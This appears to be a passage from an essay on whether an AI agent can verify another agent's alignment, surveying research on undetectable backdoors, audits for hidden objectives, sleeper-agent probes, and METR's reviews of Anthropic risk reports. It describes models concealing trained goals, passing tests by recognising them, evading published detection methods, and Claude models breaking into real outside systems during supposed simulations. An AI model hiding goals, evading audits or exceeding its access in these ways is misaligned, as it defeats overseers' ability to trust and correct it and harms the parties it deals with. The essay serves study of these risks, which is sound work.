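
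Researchers can avoid trying every input by reasoning mathematically about the weights, but so far only for small networks and precise properties. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved facts about networks of 300 artificial neurons that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, for instance that a network never recommends a certain turn when the other aircraft is in a certain position. They also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete for a common type of network, so the computation required probably grows exponentially with size in the worst case. Values are harder to check because nobody has a formula for them. The aircraft property is a statement about numbers, whereas proving that an agent "doesn't take unfair advantage of the buyer" would first require a definition that covers every conversation.

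#### Backdoors that nobody can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) provides the main support for the third premise. In its scenario, a customer pays an outside company to train a model, such as one that decides on loan applications. The company wants to be able to change any decision later by slightly altering the application.

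Two results hold under standard cryptographic assumptions when a company trains a model for a customer. The first applies to any model. If the customer can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, the company can plant a backdoor such that the customer can't feasibly find even one input on which the model differs from a clean one. In the second result, the customer also has the complete weights and the training data, and still can't feasibly tell whether the model has a backdoor.

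The second result is the one that matters to a buyer's agent holding the supplier's weights. It covers only certain networks far simpler than a modern language model, and nobody has proved the same for the language models companies use. It still rules out a general guarantee, because a verifier can't assume that a thorough enough search will reveal whatever is in the weights. The proofs also assume that a company plants the backdoor on purpose, and they don't suggest that ordinary training produces undetectable ones.

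*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), later work by Goldwasser and other colleagues, showed that for some simple kinds of function, a customer can remove the effect of a backdoor without finding out whether there was one. This helps a customer who owns the model, but the buyer's agent would have to persuade the supplier to bargain using the cleaned version.

#### What auditors have found

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal numbers produce its behaviour. To test whether interpretability can reveal hidden goals, researchers give a model a secret goal and ask others to discover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting what it believed were flaws in the system that rates AI answers, and not to reveal this when asked.

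Four teams who didn't know the goal then investigated the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal using interpretability tools, trick questions and searches through the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. The extra access therefore made a difference, but the experiment doesn't show that the weights alone would have been enough. A supplier may be unwilling to share its training data, which could include years of confidential negotiations.

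Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. The investigator was an AI agent, which makes the experiment closer to one agent examining another. Tools for inspecting a model's internals sometimes helped the investigator, but it did best with tools that used other models to generate many varied questions. It had more difficulty with models that had been given extra training to hide their behaviour. A dishonest supplier would presumably train its model this way.

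A search that finds nothing is evidence too, and how strong it is depends on how often the search finds a hidden goal when there is one. If an audit finds nine out of ten hidden goals and never raises a false alarm, a clean result makes the odds that the model has no hidden goal 10 times higher. The detection rate is hard to know, because researchers can measure it only on goals they planted themselves. A goal that emerged from ordinary training, or that a skilled opponent concealed, may be much harder or easier to find.

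### Whether hiding is harder than finding

Some researchers expect the examiner to have the advantage when one advanced AI system inspects another. The examiner can stop the model at any point, alter it and run it again thousands of times. The model can't distinguish these runs from real ones unless something in the input reveals the difference. Whatever makes the model misuse a ceiling must be active inside it when it does so. A party trying to hide something also has to defeat every method of examination, including those that researchers invent after it has handed over the weights.

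There is some evidence for this. Anthropic's earlier *Sleeper Agents* project trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a detector from such a model's internal activations on a few general questions about whether it was doing something dangerous. The detector was built without any examples of the bad behaviour, but it recognised when the model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99.

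That detector works only while the trigger is present, so it would have to monitor the supplier's agent during the negotiation. A verifier with only a copy of the weights would still have to find the trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues also caution that the bad behaviour may have been easy to detect because of how the researchers inserted it, and that misbehaviour that arises naturally could look different inside the model.

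The supplier could make examination easier by choosing a model simple enough to understand. For many tasks, several models perform about equally well, and some statisticians expect at least one of them to be that simple. The supplier could also build the agent from separate modules that others can check one by one. Both ideas have worked mainly for narrow tasks, such as predicting an outcome from a table of data. In a general agent, the parts depend on one another, and the agent could misuse a module that is harmless by itself.

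The optimistic view seems stronger for misalignment that arises by accident than for misalignment that somebody wants to conceal. Nobody designs accidental misalignment to evade the examiner's tools, whereas a dishonest supplier can test its model against every published method before handing it over. Each new method therefore helps the buyer only until suppliers learn to evade it.

### What well-placed reviewers could conclude

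In October 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published an assessment of whether a leading developer's models might be dangerously misaligned. The reviewers were human experts who wrote at length and had the developer's cooperation, so their conclusions give a rough idea of what anyone can currently establish about a frontier model's values.

Anthropic made the developer's own case in its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026. One of the report's central claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models it covers. Anthropic gives four grounds: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce misaligned models, the way it trained these models, and its direct assessment of them. It says two of the four make such misalignment "somewhat unlikely" and the other two "unlikely", so the "very unlikely" conclusion comes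 from combining them.

The strength of the combined evidence depends on whether all four grounds could be wrong for the same reason. If each one reduced the odds of misalignment to a third of their previous value and the four were independent, together they would reduce the odds to $1/81$ of their original value. But if a model that behaves well whenever somebody is watching would satisfy all four, together they might reduce the odds to only a little below a third. Anthropic lists several such possibilities among the report's limitations, including that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

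Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

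The reviewers therefore reached a conclusion about danger but could not reach one about values. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, although it made no redactions.

METR had seen more on other occasions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied unredacted drafts and an internal review, and answered questions in writing and in conversation. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, again with access to the unredacted text. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, since a misaligned model that knows it is being tested may pass.

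Evidence can be hard to interpret even with greater access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed a different question, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR had a high level of access, yet much of the confidential evidence fitted several explanations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders, including any agent that relied on the assessment, had to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

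#### Why a counterpart has less to go on

A developer can miss misconduct in its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic found three incidents in a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts. While collecting material for METR, it found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, from tests that also had internet access. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

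The buyer's agent has a few dozen messages from one negotiation. It can't question the people who trained the supplier's model, and those people work for the other side. It may have minutes to decide, whereas METR's reviewers had weeks.

The buyer also lacks the argument that did most to reassure METR, which was that the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe. Any model that can negotiate can raise its price after reading the buyer's price limit, so the buyer has to consider what the supplier's agent is inclined to do. The buyer's one advantage is that a mistake costs it a few thousand dollars, so it can accept evidence that would be far too weak for METR's question.

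In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that it is too early to talk of verifying developers' safety claims because the claims are too high-level and imprecise to confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that training taught the model to do well on benchmarks. Cotra wants evaluators to publish the evidence behind their conclusions so that others can judge it. The claim "Our agent is well aligned" is also too high-level and imprecise to confirm or refute, and a supplier would have even less reason than an AI developer to publish the evidence behind it.

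### Is proving alignment as hard as achieving it?

These difficulties have led some people to make the stronger claim that an agent can't prove its alignment to a peer until somebody has solved alignment. Solving alignment here means knowing how to train capable agents that reliably have the goals their principals intend.

Suppose a buyer's agent had a test that could tell whether any model it met was aligned. A developer could train several models, run the same test on them, and keep one that passed. As long as training sometimes produced an aligned model, this would largely solve the alignment problem. So if nobody knows how to solve that problem, nobody has such a test.

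Some researchers who think well of today's models still consider alignment unsolved. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. A buyer's agent may therefore quite often be dealing with a well-aligned agent without being able to confirm it. Confidence like evhub's comes from long experience with the models and how their developers built them, which is hard to convey in a message to a stranger.

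The claim understates the problem in one respect. A developer that knew how to train aligned models would know it had used the method, because it would have watched its own training, but a peer would still need proof. Even a complete solution to alignment would not show that a buyer could trust a supplier's agent, because an agent can be aligned with the supplier and still exploit the buyer.

The argument is about a test that works on any model and covers everything alignment involves, but most dealings need less. An agent that checks an order against a limit needs a fact about one hidden number, and the buyer in the data exchange needs to know only what a short program will do once.

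Airport security works in a similar way. Screeners only have to make it harder to carry a weapon through than to leave it at home, so they don't need to know travellers' motives or be cleverer than they are. They also know roughly what a weapon looks like, and a caught smuggler faces a known penalty. A very capable agent, by contrast, might harm the other side in a way nobody thought to check for, and if the stakes are high enough, there may be no later chance to respond.

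Even a small commercial assurance can leave such a route open. The program described earlier uses the buyer's ceiling only to choose which version of the part to offer, never to set the price. The supplier might sell a standard version for $46 and a premium version for $49.50 that costs $1 more to make, with both prices fixed in advance. If the program reads a ceiling of $50 and offers only the premium version, it keeps its promise, yet the supplier earns $2.50 more on each part. The buyer could insist on seeing both versions whatever its ceiling, but then the buyer would have little reason to disclose the ceiling.

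The reply about narrow assurances therefore holds when the parties can list in advance what would harm them. This is largely true of a payment limit but only partly true of a disclosed ceiling. It is least true when one agent gives another a month of work, access to a company's records and the freedom to decide how to proceed. Much of what the first agent then needs to know is how the second will act in situations the instructions don't cover.
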